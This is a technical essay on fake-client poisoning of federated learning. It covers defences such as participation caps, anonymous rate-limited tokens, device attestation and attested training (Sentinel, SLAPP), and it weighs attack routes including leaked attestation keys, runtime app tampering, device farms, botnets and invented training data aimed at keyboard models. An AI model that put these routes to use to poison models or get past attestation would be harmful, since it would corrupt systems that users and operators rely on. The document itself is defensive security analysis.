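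Meta's analytics system also leaves these decisions to the phone. Srinivas and colleagues list previous participation among the criteria a phone can use to accept or reject a query. In their tests, the background job ran at most twice a day. The Gboard paper mentions a policy of "sampling without replacement" that limits how often a device takes part, but doesn't explain how Google enforces it.

Gboard and Meta limit participation for reasons other than stopping attackers. Gboard's limit supports differential privacy, which protects a person less the more often their data enters the model. Meta used its limit to avoid burdening people's phones. It is reasonable to trust the client for these purposes, because users have little reason to weaken their own privacy or drain their own batteries.

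A modified client can ignore the limits by deleting its log or never keeping one. If attestation lets the server accept only updates tied to the unmodified app on an intact phone, the app will enforce its own limit, and the phone's count is about as trustworthy as the attestation. An attacker could probably still reset the count by clearing the app's data or reinstalling it. In the design by Talwar and colleagues, the client code is part of the operating system, so reinstalling an app wouldn't reset the log.

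### Limits kept by the attestation provider

Apple and Google can recognize a device even when the training server can't, so they can count its requests. Play Integrity can report roughly how many tokens an app has requested on a device in the past hour. App Attest can report approximately how many keys an app has attested on one device in the past 30 days. This count would reveal an attacker who kept reinstalling the app to make one iPhone look like many clients.

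The training server can count the contributions from each App Attest key itself, because it stores the public key and every signature includes a rising counter. But the stored key works as a pseudonym for that installation, and anyone with access to the server's records could see when it took part. Gboard's policy of discarding tokens avoids keeping such a record. The Gboard paper doesn't indicate whether Google's attestation backend limits the number of tokens per device, although a limit would be compatible with the policy.

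DeviceCheck is an intermediate solution. Apple stores two bits per device for the developer, so an attacker couldn't erase them by deleting the app. Two bits have four possible values, enough to count up to three contributions. To enforce a cap of one contribution per run, the server could instead use one value for "never took part" and the other three as labels for successive runs, and reject any phone that already carried the current run's label. The labels repeat every three runs, so the server would also reject a genuine phone that last took part exactly three runs ago.

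This approach limits what the training server learns, but the server has to contact Apple to read or change the bits, so Apple could see when each phone trained.

### Anonymous rate-limited tokens

Anonymous tokens divide the work so that no single party learns both which phone took part and what it contributed. Talwar and colleagues suggest the following procedure, based on an IETF proposal called Privacy Pass:

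1. The phone presents its device attestation to an attester. The attester can identify the phone and checks that it hasn't reached its limit, but doesn't learn what the token is for.
2. A separate issuer signs a token for a particular use, such as one data collection, without learning which phone asked for it.
3. The phone sends its contribution and the token through an anonymizing network.
4. The aggregation servers check that the token is valid and that no client has used it before.

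If the attester or the issuer worked with one of the aggregation servers, they could try to link contributions to phones by comparing when tokens were issued with when they were used. Talwar and colleagues therefore suggest that phones collect tokens at random times and save them for later.

A blind signature is what allows someone to sign a token without seeing it. Meta's service uses a related method, which in its usual form works as follows. The server has a secret number k. The phone picks a random token t, converts it into a mathematical object H(t), and disguises it by raising it to a random power b. The server raises the result to the power k and returns

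(H(t)^b)^k

The phone then removes the exponent b, leaving H(t)^k. Only someone who knows k could have computed this value, yet the server has not seen t or H(t).

Later, the phone uses an anonymous channel to send t, its data, and a checksum computed from the data and H(t)^k. The server computes H(t)^k from t and verifies the checksum. If the data were a model update, nobody could attach the token to a different update, because the checksum would no longer match.

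To limit participation, the operator has to control both how many tokens each client gets and how many times each token can be used. If M fake clients can each obtain c tokens during a run and use each one u times, they can make at most M·c·u contributions. Meta allowed tokens to be reused to save server capacity, but its server counts each token's uses and rejects the token above a set limit, which is one for sensitive uses. Meta's description doesn't mention a limit on how many tokens a client can obtain. Without one, a client could keep participating by fetching new tokens.

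The server could also require a token at check-in, which would limit r_f in the round-share formula. If every client got two tokens a day and genuine phones checked in once a day, the 10,000 fake clients in the earlier example would have a share of about 2% instead of 9.1%. Genuine phones would use up tokens even when the server didn't select them, but a limit of two a day wouldn't affect most of them.

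Talwar and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which a single enclave replaces the attester and issuer. Each phone sends its contribution with an ordinary attestation token, which may identify the phone. The enclave checks the token against a Bloom filter, a compact record of the devices that have already contributed. It then removes the token, signs the contribution and passes it on. Bloom filters can produce false positives, so the enclave would occasionally reject a phone that hadn't contributed before. Phones can verify the enclave's program before sending anything, so attestation is mutual in this design.

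Talwar and colleagues propose that the aggregation servers could also reject any batch in which contributions arrive at more than twice the expected rate. This is mainly to protect privacy, for which it is enough that about half of the contributions are genuine. Poisoning can succeed with a much smaller share of fake contributions. To keep fake clients below 5%, the servers would have to reject anything above about 1.05 times the expected rate, and normal day-to-night changes in the number of available phones would probably exceed that limit.

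Similar tokens are already in wide use on the web. Mozilla's *PACT*, a proposal for anonymous rate limits on websites, notes that Apple introduced Private Access Tokens across its devices in 2022. Each user gets a limited, renewable batch of single-use tokens based on device attestation. Google has published authentication code that accepts evidence from Play Integrity, Android key attestation or App Attest. *ARC Cryptography*, an IETF working draft from March 2026, specifies an anonymous credential that supports rate limits. These examples come from outside federated learning, but an operator could probably adapt the technology to it.

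Mozilla also explains that a rate limit works only if it is tied to something scarce, such as trusted hardware, a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account. Otherwise, an attacker who reaches the limit can create a new identity and start again.

Accepting several kinds of evidence can create a weak point. In Mozilla's design, the site can't see which kind a user presented, so it has to give every new user the same initial access, set according to the weakest kind. If a training server accepted both attested phones and free email accounts on these terms, an attacker could use email accounts and avoid the hardware requirement.

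### Account age

A server could also require each client to have an account of a minimum age. None of the documents from Google, Microsoft, Meta or the Apple researchers mentions account age as a condition for federated training or analytics. Support for this idea comes from general work against online abuse. Mozilla argues that even keeping an account on a free service takes some effort, and suggests that a service could vouch for users whose accounts are in good standing, but gives no figures for how many fake users this would stop.

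An account-age check doesn't have to reveal the user's identity to the training server. In a system like Meta's, the service that issues credentials could check the account's age while the user is logged in, and the anonymous token would show only that the account was old enough. This check would be harder to add to Google's system, which avoids logins. Play Integrity's account verdict wouldn't supply the account's age.

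If accounts had to be at least 90 days old, an attacker who wanted 10,000 fake clients would have to register 10,000 accounts at least 90 days before the attack or acquire old ones. This would prevent a sudden attack and give the operator time to notice a large group of similar registrations. But after 90 days, the attacker could use the same accounts in every training run and have them check in ten times as often as genuine clients. An age requirement therefore needs a participation cap as well. The age requirement would also exclude genuine new users for their first 90 days.

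Mozilla describes a more flexible alternative called Anonymous Credit Tokens. Each credential contains a hidden balance, which a site can raise when the user behaves well and lower when it detects abuse, without learning the balance or the user's identity. A website could use this to gradually give trustworthy users more access. It would be less useful in federated learning, where secure aggregation and infrequent participation leave the server with little behavior to judge.

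## How attackers obtain clients that pass the checks

Once a server requires attestation, an attacker can no longer enroll ordinary emulators and must obtain clients that pass. The five main ways to do this differ in which barrier they defeat and how many clients they can supply.

These methods also differ in what the attacker controls afterward. An attacker who writes the model update can use attacks such as MPAF and PoisonedFL. If the genuine app still computes the update, the attacker can only choose the data that the app trains on.

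| Route | Barrier it defeats | Main limit on scale | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked attestation keys | Proof that a physical phone exists | Revocation, especially of heavily used keys | The update |
| Flaws in a phone's hardware or system | Proof that the phone and app are intact | Usually one real phone per client | The update |
| Device farms | None, since the phones are genuine | The number of phones | Only the data |
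| Malware on users' phones | The assumption that the owner controls the phone | Infected phones that are certified and run the app | The update with system-level access, otherwise at most the data |
| Fabricated data in an unmodified app | None, since the checks don't cover data | The number of phones | Only the data |

### Leaked attestation keys

The shared attestation keys in older phones sometimes leak. Google (2019) listed accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction as reasons for revoking one.

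A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how these keys leak from keyboxes, the packages that hold attestation keys and their certificates. Manufacturers often encrypt the keybox stored on the phone so that a copy is useless on any other device. But if a manufacturer or supplier ships phones with unencrypted keys meant for testing, others can copy the keys. Google forbids this practice but cannot practically test for it automatically in every case, so it relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and on audits.

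An attacker with a leaked key can sign attestations for phones that don't exist. Each attestation can contain the server's fresh challenge, a locked bootloader status and the right app identity. The attacker can then run the fake clients on ordinary computers again, with full control of their updates.

A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor fit for large criminal campaigns. Someone spreading a fake banking app would have to reroute attestation requests from victims' phones, keep finding keys that Google hasn't revoked, and avoid using any key too much. In a poisoning attack, rerouting is largely not a problem because the attacker owns the machines that run the fake clients, but the attacker still has to keep finding unrevoked keys and limit the use of each one.

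#### How long a leaked key works

A-SIT Plus says that Google has revoked many certificates but gives no total. A total would be hard to interpret, since a single leaked key can sign any number of false attestations.

Estimates vary on how long a leaked key stays usable. A-SIT Plus cites community reports of "days to a couple of weeks" for openly traded keys, but warns that this evidence is anecdotal. It also says many keys on sale are already revoked or soon will be, and is skeptical of sellers who promise keys that last months or years.

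The security company Licel gives a longer figure in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026). It says it sees abused keys two months earlier on average, apparently meaning two months before Google revokes them. Licel sells this information, so it benefits if the gap looks large. But the figures may be compatible, because Google usually revokes a key within several days of discovering a leak, and discovery probably takes longer if the attacker doesn't share the key.

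Even two weeks is long enough for this attack. Avent and colleagues put a typical training run at one to ten days, so a key could outlast the whole run. Revoking the key afterward doesn't remove the poison from the model. The operator would have to go back to an earlier version, and couldn't tell which version was safe if the server had deleted its attestation tokens.

The server also has to check the revocation list repeatedly. If it checks only when a client enrolls, a fake client that joined on Monday can keep sending updates after Google revokes its key on Friday.

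#### Limiting the damage from a leaked key

Revoking a key that 100,000 phones share would shut out all of their honest owners. The server could instead limit the number of daily check-ins it accepts with each key. Suppose one in ten of those phones runs the training app and checks in once a day. The server would normally see 10,000 check-ins a day with that key and might set the limit at 20,000. In a system with 10 million genuine clients that each check in once a day, an attacker with one leaked key could then account for at most about 0.2% of check-ins, and an attacker with ten keys for about 2%. Without the limit, an attacker with one key could account for any share of check-ins, at least until Google noticed.

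The attacker could reach those maximums only by displacing the honest phones that share the key. A higher limit would leave room for more honest phones, but also for more fake clients.

Counting by key doesn't identify individual phones, but whoever applies the limit needs access to the keys. A server that uses Play Integrity receives only Google's verdict, so Google would have to do the counting.

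The operator could also refuse all factory-installed keys, since Google says that leaks affect only those. They are easy to recognize by their old root certificate. But this would exclude many older phones, and A-SIT Plus points out that many factory keys are well protected. Applying the per-key limit to keys under the old root seems like a reasonable compromise.

### Flaws in the phone's own protections

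An attacker can also try to break the protections on their own phone. If a hardware flaw exposes the phone's attestation key, the attacker can use that one phone to support many fake clients, as with a leaked key. If the flaw exposes only the training app's key, the attacker gets one client and can write its updates on another machine.

It is hard to say how common such flaws are. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) looked for weak implementations in trillions of samples from Android's cryptographic key system, collected on half a billion devices. Such weaknesses can be serious because some signature methods reveal the private key if the random numbers they use are predictable. But measuring weak cryptography doesn't show how many phones an attacker could use to forge attestations, or whether anyone has done so.

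The attacker may not need to defeat the protected hardware. Guardsquare's *Attestation on Android and iOS Is Not as Secure as You Think* (2025) points out that some attacks take control of Android without unlocking the bootloader. The attestation still correctly reports that the phone started the manufacturer's system. The attacker can then change the training app while it runs, and the phone's hardware will sign whatever update the altered app produces.

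Guardsquare, which sells its own app protection, also describes a flaw in iOS 14.0 to 17.0 that allowed people to install a modified app under another developer's identity. Its claim that App Attest doesn't test device security at all is hard to reconcile with Apple's description of the hardware data it validates. But Guardsquare also makes the broader claim that neither Apple's nor Google's service checks an app's code while it runs, which is consistent with the checks that the two companies describe.

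Attacks on the operating system usually need a real phone for each client, or at least for each group of clients that the participation cap allows. The operator can make suitable phones harder to find by requiring a recent security update, but this excludes people whose phones no longer receive updates. If an update can't fix a hardware flaw, the operator must either accept the risk or reject every phone with the affected chip.

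### Device farms

A device farm passes attestation because its phones are genuine. Police, prosecutors and a hacker have exposed several farms that faked activity on social media:

- Thai police seized 476 phones and about 347,200 SIM cards from a farm that generated likes and views on WeChat, according to SBS's *Thai 'click farm' raided, over 300,000 SIM cards found* (2017).
- A man in the Chinese province of Zhejiang used 4,600 phones to inflate livestream audiences, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *China scammer uses 4,600 phones to fake live-stream views and traffic*. He started in late 2022 and received a prison sentence of a year and three months, according to NextShark's *Chinese man jailed for faking livestream views using 4,600 phones*, which cites local prosecutors.
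- Doublespeed, a startup that runs AI-generated social media accounts, had more than 1,000 phones. A hacker who took control of them in 2025 revealed its operations to 404 Media, which published *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*.

The table shows the malicious share that each farm would have if every phone counted as one client.

| Farm | 100,000 genuine clients | 1 million | 10 million |
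|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 476 phones | 0.47% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Doublespeed, 1,000 phones | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Zhejiang, 4,600 phones | 4.4% | 0.46% | 0.05% |

In a system with 10 million genuine clients, an attacker would need about 109 farms the size of the one in Zhejiang to reach 4.8%, the share at which PoisonedFL broke most defenses on CIFAR-10. With 92,000 genuine clients, that one farm would be enough. Its phones would also have to run a modified app, because PoisonedFL requires the attacker to control the update.

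If the farm's 4,600 phones were always available and genuine phones were available a tenth of the time, the farm's phones would make up about 0.5% of the average round in the 10-million-client system, unless a cap limited their participation. Larger farms may exist that have not become public.

The Thai farm had about 729 SIM cards for every phone. A service that allowed one client per phone number could have faced up to 347,200 fake clients, compared with 476 if it had allowed one per physical phone.

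A Latvian case shows how easily fraudsters can get phone numbers. Police seized 40,000 active SIM cards and 1,200 SIM boxes, which each use many cards at once, according to The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025). Fraudsters used the service to create almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. An operator that checked only accounts and phone numbers would have little protection, even with an account-age rule.

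Revocation and stronger tiers don't help much against a farm whose phones are up to date, because the phones' attestations are accurate. The main defense is a participation cap for each device. The server could also limit how many clients connect from one internet address, but this would also affect honest people who share a connection, such as students in a dormitory.

### Botnets of phones and TV boxes

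The largest known Android botnets have far more devices than any of these farms, but most of the devices are cheap TV boxes. BADBOX 2.0 infected more than 10 million devices running open-source Android without Google's certification, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Zorz (2026) reports in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* that the original BADBOX had about 74,000 uncertified devices and that its latest successor runs mainly on low-cost TV boxes.

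Uncertified devices cannot reach Play Integrity's device tier. A training server that required this tier would therefore exclude nearly all of BADBOX 2.0's 10 million devices.

According to Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), the manufacturer Videostrong deliberately put a backdoor in more than 1.3 million set-top boxes and sold access to criminals. The security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026).

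At least some of these boxes were probably certified, though it isn't clear what share. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google responded by banning Videostrong from making certified devices, tightening its firmware checks for certified Android TV devices, and closing a gap in its testing.

Certification is supposed to prevent devices from shipping with backdoors. Google's *Play Protect Certified Android devices* describes hundreds of tests and a ban on preinstalled malware. But a locked bootloader only verifies that the manufacturer signed the system. If the manufacturer included a backdoor before signing the system, the device will start normally and can pass attestation.

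The operators of XCPE could also install apps without the owners' knowledge, so they didn't need to find boxes that already ran a particular app. If a tenth of the 1.3 million boxes were certified and could run the training app, they would add 130,000 clients, or about 1.3% of the total in a system with 10 million genuine ones. The real number is probably lower, because many phone apps don't work on TV boxes, and an app installed from outside Google Play would fail Play Integrity's account check.

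#### What malware can change

Infected phones are more useful to an attacker than TV boxes because they are more likely to run the training app and hold real data. Criminals have put malware in phone firmware too, though apparently on a smaller scale. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Bitdefender observed in more than 150 countries over about two years. Many of the phones appeared to be unbranded or counterfeit models and may not have been certified, but the malware had system-level privileges.

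Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware-level malware* describes another firmware backdoor, Keenadu, which loads a copy of itself into the memory of every app on the phone. Malware with this kind of access could alter a model update before the training app signs it. If the phone still passed attestation, the server would accept the update as genuine.

Ordinary malicious apps have much less power, because Android isolates apps from each other. Guardsquare describes how such an app can get the user to grant it an accessibility permission, which lets it observe and operate other apps. It could then enter false data into the training app, but it couldn't rewrite the model update.

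An attacker could still use a few infected phones to collect data, then enroll fake clients with a leaked key. In Mozaffari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, images from a single compromised client made a group of fake clients much more effective.

Uncertified boxes can support such an attack even though they can't pass attestation. XCPE and BADBOX 3.0 turned boxes into residential proxies, which route a customer's internet traffic through someone else's home connection. Zorz reports that one of the eleven proxy networks linked to BADBOX 3.0 advertises about 200,000 connections. An attacker could use these connections to make fake clients in one building appear to come from many homes, which would get around a limit based on internet addresses.

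If an infected device model passes attestation, the operator can reject every device of that model, but this also excludes honest owners. Owners of XCPE boxes cannot remove the backdoor themselves, so they would stay excluded until they bought a new device.

### Fabricated data in a genuine app

An attacker who can't get around a phone's protections can still run the unmodified app and feed it false data. Phone-farm operators already automate likes and views, so automating text entry in a keyboard app would probably not be much harder.

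The app limits what this can achieve. Consider a model that predicts the next word and stores a number bⱼ for each word j, which makes the word more or less likely in every sentence. In one step of standard training with step size ℓ, this number changes by

ℓ(yⱼ − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gave to word j, and yⱼ is 1 if the user typed that word and 0 otherwise. Since yⱼ and pⱼ are both between 0 and 1, no text can change bⱼ by more than ℓ in one step. If ℓ is 0.1 and the app trains for 50 steps, the total change cannot exceed 5. An attacker who writes the update could ask for a change of a million.

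Norm bounding reduces this advantage. If the server caps the length of updates at 1, for example, it shortens an attacker's update of length one million to 1. An attacker who controls only the data might also reach that length, but has less choice of direction. For instance, it would be hard to find text that makes the app produce PoisonedFL's random pattern of signs.

False data can still ruin a model if enough clients train on it. In Tertulino and colleagues' hospital experiment, label-flipping Sybils ruined the model when they made up half of the participants. An attacker with a phone farm would find it hard to reach that share in a large system.

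A more realistic goal for a farm is to change the model's behavior on rare inputs. If only 50 genuine users ever type a certain company's name, 500 phones that repeatedly type an insult after it could strongly influence what the keyboard suggests next. PoisonFRS exploits the same weakness in recommender systems.

The operator can limit how many examples each client contributes and how often it takes part, though this also reduces the contribution of honest people who type a lot. Differential privacy should help against a small group of attacker-controlled clients. But even proof that the app had trained correctly would not show that its data came from a real person.

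### The public record of attacks

There seems to be no public report of a fake-client attack on a deployed federated system. The evidence that such attacks work comes from experiments, and the cases above involve other kinds of fraud.

One possible reason is that attestation works well enough to discourage attackers. Another is that attackers may earn more from other kinds of fraud. The man in Zhejiang earned about $415,000 in less than four months from fake livestream audiences, according to the South China Morning Post, and it isn't obvious who would pay as much to make a keyboard's predictions worse. Recommender systems are a more likely target because people already pay to make products and videos look popular.

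Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. If an attack made a model much less accurate, the operator would probably see the drop in tests but might blame a software error or a change in users' data. Secure aggregation would prevent the operator from inspecting individual updates to find the cause. If the server had also discarded tokens and IP addresses, as Gboard's does, the operator would have no record of which clients had taken part.

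Outside researchers would have even less evidence. The security company HUMAN could investigate BADBOX 3.0 partly because the botnet produced about 40 billion ad requests a day, and because a few uncertified device models sent nearly all the requests to one family of apps. A poisoned update goes only to the training server, over the same kind of encrypted connection that honest phones use.

The operator could look for similar patterns without identifying anyone, for example by counting hourly check-ins for each phone model or attestation root. A sudden increase from one phone model would be suspicious, although the release of a popular phone would look similar at first. An attacker who added fake clients slowly and spread them across many phone models would be much harder to spot.

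## Attesting the training computation as well as the device

Device attestation doesn't show how a phone computed an update, so an attacker who alters the training app while it runs can still get the phone's hardware to sign an update that didn't come from training. Researchers have tried to close this gap by having the device's protected hardware sign the update together with evidence of how the device computed it. One prototype, Sentinel, records the training run. Another, SLAPP, also covers the collection of the training data.

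### Sentinel: recording the training run

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed Sentinel for military and other critical systems, where an attacker might break into honest participants' devices through software flaws. The system's owner adds tracking instructions to the training program before distributing it. A round then works as follows:

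1. The server sends each client the current model and a single-use challenge.
2. The client trains on its own data. A recorder in the trusted execution environment logs the control flow, which is the path the program takes through its calls, branches and returns.
3. The recorder also monitors critical variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset become read-only before training starts. The weights, gradients and loss have to change, so the recorder logs how the program changes them.
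4. The protected hardware signs a hash of the logs, the update and the challenge.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the logged path with the one that correct training would follow. It also checks that the weights changed only through the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the gradients.
6. The server combines only the updates that pass.

Because the signature covers the update, an attacker can't train honestly and then substitute different numbers.

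Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 clients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured its overhead on Raspberry Pi 5 boards. They tampered with training either by redirecting the program to a malicious optimizer or by overwriting the update while leaving the control flow intact. They used each method for both backdoors and untargeted poisoning. With Sentinel, the backdoors' success rate was 0% in all eight tests. When clients held different classes of CIFAR-10 images, the malicious optimizer's backdoor succeeded 28.3% of the time against FLTrust, 59.5% against the median and 99.9% against Krum.

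The results for untargeted attacks are less clear. According to the paper, Sentinel had the highest accuracy, but the median did slightly better in one CIFAR-10 test, at 68.5% to Sentinel's 67.2%. In another, the reported 88.5% for Krum looks like an error, because no other method exceeded 69%.

The table shows the overhead for one pass over 256 training examples.

| Model and data | Time without Sentinel | Time with Sentinel | Extra memory | Size of logs | Server's checking time |
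|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 0.3% | 119 KB | 6.2 ms |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 0.3% | 16 KB | 2.7 ms |
| LSTM, film reviews | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 0.4% | 10 KB | 2.1 ms |

Across all tests, Sentinel added 8.7% to 20% to the training time and less than 1% to memory use. The logs grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so five passes with MobileNet would presumably produce about 600 KB per round.

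Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defense against data poisoning too, but it seems to protect only against changes an attacker makes after the program has loaded the data. The server has no access to the client's data, so it can't verify that they were real to begin with.

### SLAPP: following the data from the sensor

SLAPP, from Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes's *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024), addresses this problem for small devices such as smart meters. It builds on proofs of execution, in which a device signs evidence that it ran a particular program and obtained a particular result. Existing proofs of this kind didn't cover inputs from the server or private data saved from earlier runs. Federated learning needs both, because a client trains the server's model on data it collected earlier.

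SLAPP uses a security feature called TrustZone-M, which divides a small processor into a secure half and a normal half. Software in the normal half can enter the secure half only at fixed points. To produce a proof, the system takes these steps:

1. The server sends a signed request that names a function and its inputs and includes a counter that rises each time.
2. The secure half checks the signature and the counter. It then blocks interruptions by other software and computes a hash of all the program code in the normal half.
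3. The normal half runs the function. Before the function uses saved data, the secure half compares their hash with the one it stored after the last approved run.
4. If the function changes the data, the secure half stores the new hash.
5. The secure half signs the code's hash, the request and the result, but refuses to do so if the saved data failed the comparison.
6. The server checks the signature against the code that it expects the device to have.

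For federated learning, the server first requests a run that empties the dataset, then one run for each sensor reading, and finally a training run. This links the update to the original measurements without revealing them to the server.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built a prototype on a board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of memory. The prototype trained a network of eight neurons to forecast electricity use an hour ahead from 120 hourly readings. They simulated one attack that changed the saved readings before training and another that changed the weights afterward, and SLAPP detected both. It also detected four attacks on a related system that collected meter readings with noise deliberately added instead of training a model.

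Each reading took about 0.7 seconds to collect, mostly because the processor had to hash its program code. The training run took 3.8 seconds, including the proof. In tests with more data, training took about 23 seconds and SLAPP added about 0.6 seconds, or 2.6%. The secure half needed 17.4 KB of storage and 4.7 KB of working memory. With signatures designed to resist quantum computers, a simple proof would take about 20 seconds.

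The paper states that SLAPP distinguishes poisoned from authentic data with 100% accuracy. As with the hospital credentials, this figure follows from the design's assumptions, in this case that the secure half works correctly and its keys stay secret.

### How the checks handle MPAF

Suppose each smart meter trains a model with one parameter, w, which predicts the next hour's electricity use as w times the current hour's. If x is the current reading and y the next one, a training step with step size ℓ changes w by

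−ℓx(wx − y)

The model starts at w = 1, which is right for a household with steady use. The attacker wants to move it to w′ = 0, so that it always predicts zero.

With λ set to a million, an MPAF client sends 1,000,000 × (0 − 1) = −1,000,000. Sentinel rejects this because the logs contain no valid training run that produced it. SLAPP rejects it because the secure half signed a different result. Sending −1 instead doesn't help, because even a plausible number must come from a valid run.

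But the attacker can also run the correct program on invented readings of 10 kilowatts followed by 0. With a step size of 0.01, w changes by

−0.01 × 10 × (10 − 0) = −1

This moves the model exactly to the attacker's target, and Sentinel accepts the update. SLAPP rejects the update if the attacker wrote the readings into the meter's storage. If the attacker instead connects a 10-kilowatt heater and switches it off after an hour, the meter actually measures 10 and then 0, so SLAPP accepts the update too. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes explicitly exclude attacks that manipulate what a sensor measures.

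Even so, the attacker can no longer multiply its updates by a million. With plain averaging over 1,000 clients, one such client can now move w by 0.001 in a round instead of 1,000. With a trimmed mean, this restriction matters much less, because Cao and Gong found that raising λ above about 1 hardly strengthened MPAF.

The table also includes a norm proof, which shows only that an update is within a length limit.

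| Check | MPAF at full size | MPAF scaled to the length limit | Correct training on invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm proof | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted if within the limit |
| Sentinel | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| SLAPP | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected, unless the attacker deceives the sensor |

### Does model poisoning become data poisoning?

How much attested training helps depends on whether bad data can steer a model as freely as a handcrafted update can.

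For some simple models it can, as in the one-parameter example. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that data poisoning can match any attack whose malicious gradients settle toward a fixed value. The proof applies to systems that train a personal model for each user alongside a shared one. It assumes that the loss functions are convex, so they have no misleading local minima, and that the attacker can supply as much data as necessary.

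In their MNIST experiment, one attacker with 2,000 data points made the shared model label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on, although ten honest users held 6,000 images each. Some of the attacker's images had pixel values impossible in a real picture. A version of the attack that used only valid pixel values also worked but needed much more data. The gradient attack behind this experiment failed when the system limited each user's influence on the shared model, a defense similar to norm bounding.

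The proof doesn't cover deep neural networks in general. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested such networks by computing a harmful gradient at each training step and searching for images that would produce a similar one. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, and most networks have far more parameters than that, so an exact match may not exist.

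With standard gradient descent and plain averaging, three of four runs collapsed when 1% of the images were poisoned. When the server used Adam, a training method that rescales gradients, poisoning 20% of the images lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to about 62%. Sending malicious gradients directly reduced the model to random guessing at 1%, even with Adam. Restricting the attacker to data therefore helped much more with Adam than with standard gradient descent, where it made very little difference.

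These attackers knew the current weights and chose new images at every step. Sentinel keeps the dataset fixed during a client's local training, so an attacker could adapt it only between rounds. The attack also used a separate set of realistic images, which a fake client would have to find or generate. But an attacker may not need such elaborate data. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that carefully chosen label flips can substantially reduce accuracy, even against the median and the trimmed mean.

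### What the phone's hardware would have to do

Both prototypes assume that the attacker can't physically tamper with the device. This is reasonable for a remote attacker who breaks into other people's smart meters, but the owner of a phone farm has physical access to every phone and might extract a signing key. The owner could then sign logs of training runs that never happened.

Sentinel also trusts the privileged software that controls access to memory, which on a phone would probably include the core of the operating system. An attacker who took over Android itself, not just the training app, might therefore be able to defeat the recorder.

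SLAPP doesn't require the normal software to be trusted, but the server has to know all of it. This is practical for a meter with one fixed program. A phone has many apps that change often, and blocking interrupts during training would freeze the phone. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest locking the relevant memory instead, so other tasks can continue.

App developers generally can't install their own programs in a phone's trusted execution environment, so Google, Apple or the phone's manufacturer would have to provide the recorder. Ordinary attestation already comes with the phone.

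Hospitals and other institutions could adopt attested training more easily. *CrowdGuard* (2022) calls it reasonable to assume that they train on powerful machines with trusted hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's OpenFL as designed for such hardware. Participants train inside enclaves, and the server's enclave checks which code they ran before accepting their updates.

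### Combining attested training with secure aggregation

Sentinel sends the server each update in readable form, which secure aggregation is supposed to prevent. If a client masked its update after the hardware signed it, the signature would no longer match.

The solution is to check the update, mask it and then sign the masked version, all inside protected hardware. Lie and Maniatis (2017) proposed this order in *Glimmers* for contributions to online services. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, where two clients hold 5 and 7 and share a mask of 100, the hardware would check 5 and 7 but sign 105 and −93. The server could verify both signatures and still learn only the total.

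Lie and Maniatis described the approach for Intel processors and did not test it on phones. In their example, a malicious user contributes the value 538 to a keyboard model whose values should lie between 0 and 1. The protected program would catch this value but not a false one within the range, so they suggested comparing the contribution with the user's actual key presses.

Sentinel could work the same way if its hardware signed the masked update along with the logs. The logs would still reveal roughly how many examples the client had, because their size depends on that number. Signing with a separate key for each client would also let the server recognize returning clients, which Google's anonymous design was meant to prevent.

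### Proofs that don't need trusted hardware

Norm proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement about its update without revealing the update. In the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, for example, clients prove that they reported the lengths of their updates correctly, within a small rounding error.

These proofs can add substantial communication and computation. With *RoFL* (2021), a client training a model with 262,000 parameters must send 75 MB, 72 times as much as without the protection. Limiting the update's largest single value instead of its length reduces this to 51 MB. *Armadillo* aims to reduce delays. It combines one set of updates in three rounds of communication, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier protocol with 1,000 clients, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computation.

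Because the proofs rely only on mathematics, an attacker can't defeat them by breaking into a phone, but an emulator can produce them as easily as a real phone can. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a client can also prove, with more computation, that it carried out a training step correctly. This proof would rule out MPAF without requiring trusted hardware, but it wouldn't stop a client from training correctly on invented data.

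### Google's alternative: training on attested servers

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone uses attested training on phones. Google has instead moved training for some Gboard models to its servers. As Daly and colleagues describe, phones now upload encrypted training data, and attested server hardware computes the gradients. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to decrypt its data. Google's staff can see the programs' results but not the data.

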